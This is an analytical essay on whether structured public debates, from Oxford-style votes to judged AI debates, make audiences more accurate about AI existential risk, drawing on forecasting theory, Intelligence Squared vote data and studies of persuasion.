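# Does structured public debate make people more accurate about AI risk?

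## What would it mean for a debate to make an audience more accurate about AI risk?

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People who study the subject disagree widely about how large it is. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but claims no precision for the figure (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Chivers quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and very soon (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Franzen is sceptical, and worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people (*Why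 I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk at 25% and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.1% (*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, 2026).

Organisers and researchers present disputes like this to audiences in several ways. In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a fixed motion and the audience votes before and after, as it did at the Munk Debate on AI in 2023. A moderated talk has one main speaker and a host who raises objections. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them a balanced briefing, small-group discussion and time to question experts, and then survey them again, usually alongside a control group. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose methods together and look for evidence that would settle the dispute. In a judged debate between AI systems, two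 models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which is correct.

### Opinion, confidence and accuracy

Any of these events can change what people think (their opinion), how sure they are of it (their confidence) and how close it is to the truth (their accuracy). Persuasion is a change in opinion. Organisers can measure opinion and confidence with a short questionnaire, but they can measure accuracy only if somebody knows the right answer.

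Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a moderated talk at Harvard in March 2026 and matched the answers of 89 people who responded both times. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their average confidence in that estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Soares was also the speaker, and was presenting a book that argues the risk is very high. The answers show that opinion and confidence changed, but nobody can tell from them whether 56.9% is a more accurate estimate than 50.5%.

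When answers do become known, there are two standard ways to grade stated probabilities. One is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches results. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated person holds at 70% turn out to be true. Checking calibration takes many claims, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any forecast. A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. If it rains on 40% of days in a city, a forecaster who gives every day a 40% chance of rain is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

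The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a debate moves everyone in an audience from 40% to 60% on some claim:

| | The claim proves true | The claim proves false |
|---|---|---|
| Audience at 40%, before | 0.36 | 0.16 |
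| Audience at 60%, after | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The 20-point shift improves the score by 0.20 if the claim is true and worsens it by 0.20 if the claim is false. Over many such claims, the same shift would improve the average score only if more than half of them proved true.

Accuracy can change even when average opinion doesn't. Suppose half the audience starts at 10% and half at 70%, and after the debate everyone says 40%. The average is 40% both times, so comparing averages would show no change. Yet the average individual Brier score falls by 0.09 whether the claim turns out true or false, because the half that started further from the outcome improves by more than the other half worsens.

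### What a predictable shift suggests

Even without an answer key, probability theory limits how a reasonable audience can expect its beliefs to change. Suppose a listener expects to hear either a strong case or a weak one. Their present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each case, weighted by the chance of hearing it. A listener at 40% who expects, on average, to leave the debate at 60% therefore has a reason to be at 60% already. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale; *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) connects it to the older idea of a fair game, in which no player can expect to gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave the principle the name that most writers on AI risk use.

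Calibration leads to the same result. Suppose an audience holds a hundred claims at 40% before a series of debates. If the audience is calibrated, forty of them are true. If it is still calibrated after the debates, its new estimates must also average 40%. If the average rose to 60%, the audience was miscalibrated before the debates, after them, or both.

The principle allows people to predict which way they will probably move, though it is often taken to rule this out. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains that a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but has a 1% chance of dropping to zero. In Carlsmith's second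 example, a reader in 2023 thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be alarmingly capable, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. The reader's overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Once the reader learns how capable GPT-6 is, that estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the average change is zero. For the same reason, good forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline often drift down day after day. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, attributes this to skew in the possible outcomes, because on most days the event doesn't happen, but on the rare day it does, the forecast would rise sharply.

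People's current estimates should still equal the average of what they expect to believe later, which tightly limits how likely they can think a large rise from a small probability is. Carlsmith notes that nobody should see more than a one-in-ten chance that their own estimate will later grow tenfold. A sceptic who enters a debate at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of leaving it at 10% or higher.

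If talks about AI risk repeatedly raise people's estimates, either the estimates beforehand are too low or the ones afterward are too high, but the shift alone does not show which. Carlsmith made the first mistake. In an earlier report, Carlsmith had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would arrive by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed. Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that when the time came, and so decided that the 5% had been too low. A nervous airline passenger also knows that a crash will seem more likely once on board, but has no reason to raise the estimate beforehand. A debate on AI may raise estimates because it makes people think through an argument they had been avoiding, or because it frightens them in the way that being on a plane frightens the passenger.

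A single debate cannot show whether an audience's shift in opinion is an error. Everyone hears the same speeches, so if one side happens to have better evidence, a reasonable audience will move toward it together. Testing for error requires many debates or a prediction made in advance.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) studies a mathematical model of people who do not fully trust their source of information, and sorts every predictable shift in their beliefs into three types. Beliefs may move toward one particular answer whatever people thought before, as they would if the more eloquent side always won. They may move further toward the answer people already favoured, as one would expect of hardened partisans. Or they may move away from that answer, so that extreme views become more moderate, which could happen if listeners treated any two speakers who share a stage as equally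 credible.

There is some evidence that predictable shifts go with lower accuracy, though it comes from AI models. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared large language models' beliefs before and after reasoning about a question, and measured how well the starting belief predicted the change. The models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, and on questions with known answers this tendency went with worse Brier scores. The measure would miss a shift shared by the whole audience, which matters for debates. It is the slope of a line relating the change to the starting belief, so it would be zero if every listener's estimate rose by 20 points regardless of their starting view.

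Changes in confidence are harder to interpret. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that when a rational person's beliefs move, that person must on average also become more certain about the state of the world. One common measure of uncertainty multiplies a probability by its complement, which gives 0.24 at both 40% and 60%. By this measure, the audience in the table above moved a long way without becoming surer of the outcome. This can happen once to a rational audience, but an audience that did it repeatedly would be changing its beliefs too much for what it had learned. The Harvard survey measured a different kind of confidence, how sure people were of their own estimates. The joint rise in estimates and confidence is consistent with belief updating, as Kestin and Soares say, but it is equally consistent with an audience that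 heard mostly one side and found it convincing.

### Why nobody can score the forecasts, and what researchers use instead

A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked against an outcome until 2100 unless the catastrophe happens sooner, in which case there may be nobody left to check it. Irving expects the most basic disagreements to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Lohn adds that existential risks have no history of repeated events from which analysts could collect statistics, as they do for car accidents and computer intrusions. Most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from a lack of knowledge.

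Forecasts also affect what people do. If a debate alarms enough people, governments may act and the danger may pass. A forecast of high risk would then get a bad Brier score even if it was right about where things were heading. Respondents to the Harvard questionnaire had to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, which was meant to avoid this problem. But if someone does impede the companies, those forecasts never resolve.

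Lohn adds that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One person may say 25% because they are 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. Another may say 25% with almost no evidence either way, because the little they have favours safety three to one. A good debate could give the second person as much evidence as the first and leave their answer at 25%, so a survey that asked only for the probability would record no change.

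Researchers therefore measure proxies for accuracy. The simplest is factual knowledge, or whether people know more about AI after the event than before. A quiz has right answers, but somebody has to choose the questions, and no set of facts about present systems determines a particular probability of catastrophe. People who know most of the same relevant facts still disagree widely about the risk.

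Near-term forecasts are a closer measure of accuracy about AI risk, since they are at least predictions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. One question asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Most importantly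 here, accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk, so a debate that improved an audience's short-range forecasts would give little reason to trust its view of the long-range danger. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

Another possible measure is whether an audience has moved closer to expert opinion, but the result depends on which experts are chosen. Kestin and Soares compare their audience with 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, and whose median answer was 5% and mean 16.2%. An audience that settled on 10% would be at double the median but well under the mean. The Harvard audience began far above both figures and then moved up, so by either one the event made people less accurate. If the standard is Irving's 50% instead, they began almost exactly right. The researchers' answers were also more than two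 years old by the time of the event, and AI had improved a great deal since.

The remaining substitute is performance on similar questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Researchers test judged debate between AI systems this way, and it is the only one of the four substitutes that measures accuracy directly. Its weakness is that questions with known answers differ from questions about AI risk, which are hard to argue about because nobody has settled them. A format that helps people find the right answer in a text they have not read may help much less when the evidence does not yet exist.

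### Two old arguments about arguing

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for hearing opponents in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that someone who knows only their own side of a question knows little even of that, and that they need to hear objections from people who believe them and will press them as hard as they can, not just from a friendly teacher. In the modern version of the argument, an opponent looks for flaws in an expert's case and the audience judges them. The opponent has the knowledge and motive to find flaws, and recognising a flaw after someone has pointed it out is often much easier than finding it. At Harvard, for instance, Kestin suggested to Soares that language models might be better able to understand human goals because they learn from human writing, a point that a newcomer to the subject might never have thought of.

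An opponent also helps listeners allow for the fact that advocates pick their evidence. Demski advises estimating how good a case a clever advocate would probably make, and responding only to the difference between that and the case one hears. A speech that sounds favourable but is weaker than expected should lower one's belief. This comparison is hard to make while listening to a single speaker, and easier when a capable opponent has had every chance to rebut the case.

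The case against debate goes back to Plato. In the *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that a trained speaker could persuade an assembly to choose him over a doctor as public physician. Socrates replies that this works only because the assembly does not know medicine. Most audiences for a debate on AI don't know the subject either, and they are worse off in one respect, because the city would at least have found out eventually whether its physician could cure anyone. A debater who makes a false claim about AI that the other side cannot rebut in two minutes faces no penalty, then or later.

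Motivated reasoning makes this worse. People look harder for faults in arguments they dislike than in arguments they welcome, so a debate between two able speakers can give each camp better reasons for what it already thought. He et al. found the same kind of entrenchment in language models across the reasoning methods they tried, including one in which a model debated a copy of itself. Mill conceded that free discussion often hardens partisans, but thought it benefits the calmer bystander who has no stake in either side. That bystander still has to be able to tell a sound objection from a merely impressive one, and Socrates thought the assembly could not do this.

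## What does a before-and-after audience vote measure?

The best-known series of Oxford-style debates in the United States is Intelligence Squared US, which began in 2006 and now calls itself Open to Debate. Each side has two or three experts. Each speaker has seven minutes to open and two to close, and in between the teams spend about half an hour answering each other, the moderator and the audience. Audience members vote for the motion, against it or undecided, both before and after the debate. The side that gains the most percentage points wins, as the moderator, John Donvan, explained in Slate's *How Does a Debate Moderator Work* (2015).

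The size of the final majority doesn't decide the winner. When the series debated whether to legalise psychedelics, support fell from 74% to 62% and opposition rose from 11% to 30%, according to Donvan in *Legalize Psychedelics*. The opponents won under the rule, even though the audience still favoured legalisation by about two to one. Donvan told Slate that the audience votes on which side "argued the best", but the ballot records what people think of the motion. Someone who thought one side argued better but was still wrong can't record that.

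The first vote is subtracted because a final vote alone would mostly show what people thought when they bought their tickets. The political scientist Lee Drutman analysed 119 of the debates for Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022) and found that the winning side's share of the decided vote rose by about 10 points on average. The median rise was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. Drutman suggests the gap arises because audiences know least about scientific subjects and have few party loyalties to guide them there. A motion about AI would fall under science and technology, so a large swing is roughly what we would expect from the series' record, whichever side has the better case.

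### Who moved

In June 2018 the series debated the motion "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous". At the start 57% of the audience were for it, 25% were against and 18% were undecided. In the second vote 56% were for it and 35% were against, and Donvan declared the opponents of the motion the winners, according to Open to Debate's transcript.

Since 2012 the organisers have also recorded how individuals moved, so it is possible to look behind these totals. O'Connell, in *Winning a Debate*, did so, and found that the losing side had been the more persuasive one by another reasonable standard. It converted 44% of the people who began against it, while its opponents converted only 26% of the people who began against them. It also won over more of the undecided, 39% to 33%. Combining those rates with the announced totals gives this transition table, in which each figure is a rounded percentage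 of the whole audience:

| | For, after | Against, after | Undecided, after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, before | 38 | 15 | 4 | 57 |
| Against, before | 11 | 14 | 0 | 25 |
| Undecided, before | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Total after | 56 | 35 | 9 | 100 |

The motion's supporters won over 11 of their 25 opponents and lost 15 of their own 57. They gained a larger share of the other side than they lost of their own (44% versus 26%), but a smaller number. If all other vote changes had stayed the same, they would have needed to convert about 66% of their opponents to draw.

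The announced totals moved by one point on one side and ten on the other, but the cells off the diagonal show that 43% of the audience changed their answer. The published swing can't reveal this, because far fewer changes could have produced the same totals. If nine undecided people and one supporter in every hundred had joined the opposition, the result would again have been 56, 35 and 9, with only 10% of the audience changing their answer.

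A debate can change many people's minds and still leave the audience wrong about as often as before. In the table, 18 people in every hundred moved to "for" from another position, and 21 moved to "against". If the motion were a factual claim with a right answer, at least 18 in every hundred would have moved to the wrong side, whichever side that was.

This debate's turnover was not unusual. After a debate on whether Western democracy was threatening suicide, Donvan reported in Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* that 8% of the audience had switched from for to against and another 8% from against to for. These switches cancelled out, and the motion won on the undecided, who fell from 28% to 6%. Over more than 170 debates, an average of 47% of the audience changed their opinion, according to an organiser interviewed for PCMA's *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement*. That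 figure measures turnover, so it can't be compared directly with Drutman's 10 points.

O'Connell compared the official rule for choosing a winner with an alternative across 88 debates. Under the alternative, a side won only if it converted a larger share of its opponents and a larger share of the undecided. Otherwise there was no winner. The two rules produced opposite winners in six debates, and in all six the side that began with more support lost under the official rule and won under the alternative. A debate on cutting the Pentagon's budget was nearly a tie, with swings of nine points and eight, but others were not close. Support for the motion "The GOP Must Seize the Center or Die" rose 2 points and opposition rose 14, although the motion's supporters had converted a larger share of their opponents and of the undecided.

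O'Connell's alternative is also biased, because a side that starts with at least half the audience nearly always wins. This is partly because losing a few people takes away a large percentage of a small side. There is probably no neutral way to reduce a table of nine numbers to one winner, so anyone who wants to know how a debate affected its audience needs the whole table.

### Why the popular side tends to lose

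The official rule has the opposite bias, and a little algebra shows where it comes from. Leave out the undecided for a moment. Let p be the share of the audience in favour at the start, and let the same fraction s of each camp switch sides. The share in favour afterwards is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p + s(1 − 2p).

If p is above one half, the last term is negative and the majority shrinks. With 75% in favour and a tenth of each camp switching, 7.5% of the audience switch to against and 2.5% switch to in favour, so support falls to 70%. The team arguing against the motion gains five points and wins, although both teams were equally persuasive. A second debate with the same switching rate would bring support down to 66%, and a long series of them would move any audience towards an even split.

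If undecided voters divide equally between the sides, the smaller camp still gains more than the larger one. When a share s of each camp switches sides, the difference in gains is 2s times the gap between the camps' starting shares. If the camps start at 57% and 25% and a tenth of each switches, the smaller camp gains 6.4 percentage points more.

The record of the series mostly fits. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson looked at its first 27 debates and found that the side with less support at the start almost always gained. Drutman found the same tendency in the longer run of 119, strongest on science and technology and much weaker on politics and economics. O'Connell looked at the seven debates in which at least 60% of the audience began in favour, and the other side won six of them. With only seven debates, a fair coin would give the opposition six or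 more wins about 6% of the time. There was no similar pattern when the "against" side began far ahead. O'Connell also compared the 11 debates that began with 55% or more in favour with all the rest, and found a difference in the swing that would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. But this work was exploratory. O'Connell chose the cut-off after looking at the data and warns that the popular motions may have differed from the others in some other way. The official rule looked reasonably fair for motions that began with between 20% and 50% support, as most did. All three analyses draw on the same series, so they do not independently confirm one another.

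Part of the pattern in Hanson's and Drutman's data may arise without anyone changing sides. Drutman used each side's share of the decided vote. If no supporter or opponent in the safe-spaces audience had moved and the undecided had split evenly, the count would have gone from 57 for and 25 against to 66 for and 34 against. The motion's share of decided voters would have fallen from about 70% to 66%, but the debate would have been a draw under the official rule.

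Alex Tabarrok, also an economist, treated the tendency as a puzzle about rationality in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). He argued that if the teams are evenly matched on average, support should go up about as often as it goes down, which is conservation of expected evidence applied to a whole series of debates. He doubted the equal-switching explanation because opinion in the wider world does not drift towards 50:50. People agree, for example, that the moon is not made of cheese. Hanson guessed that the debate format causes the drift, because an audience that hears a position get half the time on a prominent stage starts to think it about as plausible as its rival. That would also answer Tabarrok's doubt, since positions like the cheese theory don't get equal time elsewhere.

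The shrinking majority is also not necessarily irrational, because conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities, and a vote rounds a probability to yes or no. If everyone in an audience thinks a motion is 60% likely to be true, they all vote for it. If the debate then moves half of them to 90% and half to 30%, their average belief is still 60%, as the principle requires, but support drops from 100% to 50%. A mildly convinced majority can therefore shrink predictably even when everyone in it reasons well. Unlike a vote, a questionnaire that asked for probabilities could distinguish this from the error Hanson has in mind.

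### What else changes between the two votes

A swing can also have causes that have little to do with argument. The debate series has no control group of similar people who vote twice without hearing the debate, or who spend the same two hours reading a briefing. Some people who are nearly undecided will tick a different box the second time for no reason. If the same fraction of each camp does this, the formula above applies to them too, and the majority shrinks without anyone being persuaded. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 43% turnover on safe spaces came from this random switching.

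In many audiences, a surprisingly large share of people say they are undecided. Tabarrok pointed to a debate on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, at which 30% of the audience said they had no view. He found it hard to believe that so many people had heard nothing in ten years that settled the question for them, and that most then made up their minds in one evening. He thought it more likely that they were lying. Someone who already supports one side can help it by voting "undecided" before the debate and sincerely after it, or help it twice as much by voting for the other side before the debate.

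At the Soho Forum, a debate series with almost the same rule, the side against the motion once published a message before a debate proposing that people game the vote, and then won by 2.43 points. The forum labelled the result as open to question, though its director, Gene Epstein, says in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that only a handful of subscribers read the message and that there is no evidence it affected the outcome. He believes that most people vote sincerely and that those who don't tend to cancel out. Even so, he treats any margin under 5 points as a dead heat, which covers 14 of the forum's first 60 debates. He says he regards the vote mainly as extra drama for the evening.

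The Soho Forum's software counts only people who vote both times. This matched sample is a useful precaution, because otherwise people who leave early can shift the result even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if a hundred people start out evenly divided and ten opponents of the motion leave before the second vote, support rises from 50% to nearly 56%. Matching removes this error, but it can't show what the people who left were thinking.

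Audience members can also change how they interpret a motion during the debate. In 2013 the economist Bryan Caplan argued for "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere" at Intelligence Squared. His side lost 4 points and the other side gained 28, as he reported in Bet On It's *Debate Results*. In Econlib (2013), Caplan suggested that many people had first voted for the motion to show that they liked immigration, and noticed only during the debate that it would abolish every restriction on who could work where. His main evidence was his teammate, who had written against giving visas to every foreign science graduate before the debate took place, and afterward sent out a newsletter expressing reservations about open borders. Caplan reasoned that if a speaker for the motion had never believed it literally, much of the audience probably hadn't either.

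One reader objected, pointing out that Caplan's side had lost only 4 points and that his opponents had won by taking most of the undecided voters, who made up a third of the room. Another answered that the undecided might also have misread the motion, and would have started out against it if they had understood it. Caplan offered to bet that his side would win a rematch if the moderator read out a literal definition before both votes. That would be a fair and easy test, and it would suit motions on AI, where "threat" can mean anything from job losses to extinction.

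Finally, Drutman describes the audience as self-selected and unrepresentative. Its members are probably better educated and more interested in argument than most people, so a swing in their votes can't be assumed to hold for the public. A larger audience of the same sort would make it easier to distinguish a swing of a few points from chance, but it would be no more representative.

### What winners do

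The swing might serve as a rough substitute for accuracy if it tracked the quality of the arguments. Several groups of computational linguists have used the Intelligence Squared transcripts to study what correlates with winning.

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied 108 debates held between 2006 and 2015. They defined each side's talking points as the words that most distinguished its opening speeches from the other side's, then measured how much of the later discussion each side spent on its own points and how much on its opponents'. They also looked for new points, which were words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side used at least twice. In a debate on whether millennials stood a chance, for instance, the defenders of millennials called them digital natives, and the other side used "digital" in replying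 that Generation X had founded the companies that made them so.

Winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did. They also tended to drop their own prepared points more sharply once the discussion started, although that difference was less certain. Annotators read 50 examples to see how winners used the borrowed words. The debaters were challenging the opponent's point in 26 examples and supporting it in 7. Another 4 were unclear, and in 13 the words did not express the same idea. So winners seem to have taken up their opponents' points mostly to rebut them.

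A statistical model that used these features picked the winner in 63% of debates, or 65% when it first selected the most useful ones. Guessing would give about 50%. Models given only how much each side spoke, or only which words it used, did no better than chance. Counting laughter and applause gave 60%. There were 105 debates to predict after ties were removed, so the gap between 65% and 60% is about five debates.

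Audiences appear to favour debaters who answer objections, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that debates reward engagement. Mill's case for hearing opponents depends on people giving such answers. However, a debater can answer an objection well and still be wrong, and the study counted answers without checking whether they were correct. Zhang and colleagues also adopted the official rule for who won, reasoning that it separates the effect of the conversation from the audience's prior leaning. Equal switching shows that it does so only partly. Their features did not include the starting vote, so a team may sometimes have won more because it started with few supporters than because of anything it said.

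Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate what debaters said from how they said it. Their model divided each of 118 debates into topics, about 14 on average, and labelled each topic as strong or weak for each side. It inferred these labels, without human annotation, by learning which combinations of topic and style went with winning in other debates. In a debate on the death penalty, the model rated the execution of innocent people as a strong topic for abolition, regardless of who raised it or how they phrased their case.

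The full model correctly predicted the winner in 87 debates (73.7%), compared with 78 (66.1%) for a model that had the same information about style but none about strength. The 73.7% figure is the best result from eight versions of the full model, the least accurate of which reached 67.8%. About 61% of winners' changes of subject led to a topic that was strong for them, compared with 54% for losers.

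The model learned strength from audience votes, so a "strong" topic is one that tends to persuade. This is a narrower meaning than the paper's title implies when it suggests that the better case wins. A misleading statistic that always persuaded audiences would count as very strong. The best evidence that strength means something more comes from three people who read the arguments without knowing the results. They rated 44% of topics as strong for the eventual winners and 30% for the losers. But their agreement was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Like the audiences, they were also judging how good an argument seemed.

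*Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes* (Paxton and Dale, 2014) found no relationship between hedging, with words like "may" and "perhaps", and winning the audience vote in 48 debates. Paxton and Dale had expected hedging to win votes by making experts seem less overconfident. About 95 students also rated a photograph of each debater, and more attractive speakers did better when they argued for a motion and worse when they argued against one. Heavier use of negative emotional words, by either team, was associated with a win for the side against. It is odd that both effects depend on which side is "for" and which is "against", because organisers can usually word a motion either way round. The results deserve some doubt. The analysis treated more than 6,000 speaking turns as separate observations although they came from only 48 debates with 48 outcomes,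 which makes chance patterns look more certain than they are. The study's failure to detect an effect of hedging also doesn't show that there is none, and its count of hedges included every "would" and "could", whether or not the word expressed uncertainty.

All three studies analyze the audience as a whole. In *Persuasion of the Undecided*, Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019) used individual votes from debate.org, a website where users argued in writing and other users voted. They tried to predict which debater had persuaded the voter in 4,360 cases where an undecided voter chose a side and 2,642 where a voter switched sides. Their best models were right in 69.0% of the undecided cases and 67.2% of the switches, compared with 57.4% and 59.4% for always guessing the side that succeeded more often.

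The language of the debate was more useful for prediction than facts about the voter, but one such fact did help, namely how closely the voter's opinions on other controversies matched each debater's. This held even for people who said they were undecided. Some of them may have been leaning towards the debater they resembled before they read the debate, as Tabarrok suspected of his theatre audiences, though they need not have lied about being undecided. The study left out everyone whose mind did not change, so its results show which side persuaded people but not how hard people are to persuade. The team also expected undecided voters to respond more to content and committed voters more to style. Different features did matter for the two groups, but removing any one of them usually changed accuracy by only a point or two.

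The most recent of these studies, *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), matched Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written Oxford-style debates. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth among the 21 competitors. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. Newer systems are more persuasive, at least in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's policy views 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did.

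Belluzzo and colleagues also asked the raters for their own position on the motion before and after the debate. Raters tended to move towards whichever side they had named as the winner, human or machine. Good arguments could have persuaded them, but it is equally possible that people say the side they now agree with argued better. In that case, asking an audience to judge the arguing separately from the motion might not add much.

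Each of these studies predicts or records which side persuaded an audience. None tests whether that side was right, even with the substitutes for accuracy available for AI risk, such as a factual quiz or a forecast that later resolves. Most of the motions would be hard to test this way, including "Men Are Finished", which had the largest swing in Drutman's list, at 46 points in favour.

### New arguments and good ones

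Caplan has a more specific complaint about what the votes reward, which he published in Econlib (2020) even though he had won his debate on immigration. He argues that underdogs have an advantage, because a side that nobody agrees with at the start cannot lose. In his view, a point so familiar that everyone has already taken it into account cannot add to the swing, because the first vote reflects it. Most of the audience won't follow a point that takes a long explanation, so it won't affect the second vote either. The winning points are therefore ones the audience hasn't heard but which sound good immediately. He suggests that an effective one for an audience of young Democrats is that immigration could hurt poor Americans.

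The first half of this is less damaging than it sounds, because listeners should respond to what is new to them and ignore what they have already counted. The second half is a problem because an argument's appeal in its first minute is a poor guide to how it will look after an hour's checking, and the second vote comes before anyone has checked. If one side has short arguments and the other has long ones, the side with the short arguments will do better on stage regardless of who is right. Caplan offers no data for any of this. It is an experienced debater's account of what works, although it fits Drutman's finding that audiences move most on subjects they know least about.

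The people who run the debates are more hopeful. Drutman's reading of the 119 results, which the organisers published, is that people can change their minds when both sides get a fair chance and that the quality of debate matters. Robert Rosenkranz, the founder of the series, told him that people who had voted the same way twice often said they were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable. Open to Debate presents this as a success that the vote misses. It may well be, since becoming less certain, or less contemptuous of the other side, could improve someone's calibration even if the table records them as not having moved. But Rosenkranz also says that the most successful debaters combine compelling arguments with an emotional appeal, and Donvan credits their swings to arguing well and "laying on some charm too". The organisers' belief that good arguments help is compatible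 with Caplan's claim that attractive bad ones help as well, and the vote total does not show how much each contributes.

### Televised election debates

Audience swings of ten points or more look very large beside the effects found in debate studies that use better methods and a longer delay. *Vote Choice Formation and Minimal Effects of TV Debates* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) uses surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, with 253,000 observations. Interviewers surveyed new people each day before an election, then asked the same people afterwards how they had voted. Le Pennec and Pons could therefore see what share of people had already settled on their final choice at any point in the campaign. That share rose by 17 percentage points over the last 60 days.

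Le Pennec and Pons then estimated how much of the rise came from televised debates between the leading candidates, using 56 debates in 31 elections. Earlier researchers had often compared polls before and after a single debate, which attributes the effects of other campaign events to the debate. Because the 56 debates took place at different times before election day, Le Pennec and Pons could estimate the ordinary movement of opinion on each day of a campaign and check whether a debate added to it. They detected no added movement, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an increase of more than half a percentage point in the share of people who had reached their final choice. On average, a debate accounted for at most 3% of the movement over the last two months. They found no effect even among people who said they had watched.

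The contrast may arise because debate effects fade. In an earlier laboratory experiment, which Le Pennec and Pons discuss, 145 people watched a presidential debate in 2004, and their ratings of the candidates changed substantially right afterward. The election surveys showed no change in vote intentions one to three days after a debate, and Le Pennec and Pons infer that the effects disappear quickly. An Oxford-style audience votes minutes after the closing speeches, when any such effect would be near its peak.

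The comparison with presidential debates is imperfect because people choosing a president have party loyalties and have seen months of other coverage, while someone at a debate on an unfamiliar motion may be hearing the main arguments for the first time. Le Pennec and Pons note that experiments with candidate debates in low-income democracies, where voters had little other information, found substantial effects on votes. Many listeners may be in a similar position on AI risk, in which case a debate could have a more lasting effect on them than a presidential debate has on voters. Testing this would require asking the same people again some weeks later.

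## What happened when audiences heard AI risk debated?

Organisers or speakers have published before-and-after audience figures for four events on the promise or danger of advanced AI: a private debate at a trading firm in 2011, an Intelligence Squared debate in 2016, the Munk Debate in 2023 and the Harvard talk in 2026. The figures measure opinion and, at Harvard, confidence. They do not measure accuracy, because no one gave the audiences a factual quiz or asked them for forecasts that would soon resolve. A few speakers made predictions that people can now check, which is the closest these events come to a test of accuracy.

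### Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2011

In June 2011 Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They had argued about the same subject for half of 2008 on a blog they then shared. The motion concerned an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI. Yudkowsky argued that whoever achieved one first would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson thought it very unlikely that a single team could find an idea powerful enough to take its AI from obscurity to world domination in a few weeks.

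Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 after it. Hanson took this as a win, but gave himself little credit because contrarians usually win such debates. He had "won" an earlier debate against Bryan Caplan in the same sense, cutting Caplan's lead from 42–10 to 25–20.

His explanation fits the Caplan debate better than this one. When the same percentage of each camp switches sides, a large lead shrinks by many more points than a small one. Yudkowsky's share of the votes fell from 53% to 49%, which would have required about 63% of each camp to switch.

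The 20 missing votes matter more. A commenter who had heard the recording said the number of undecided people went up, and many of the 20 may therefore have stayed but become undecided. If each side had lost the same fraction of its voters, the second count would have been about 34 to 31 for Yudkowsky, so the result depended on two or three people.

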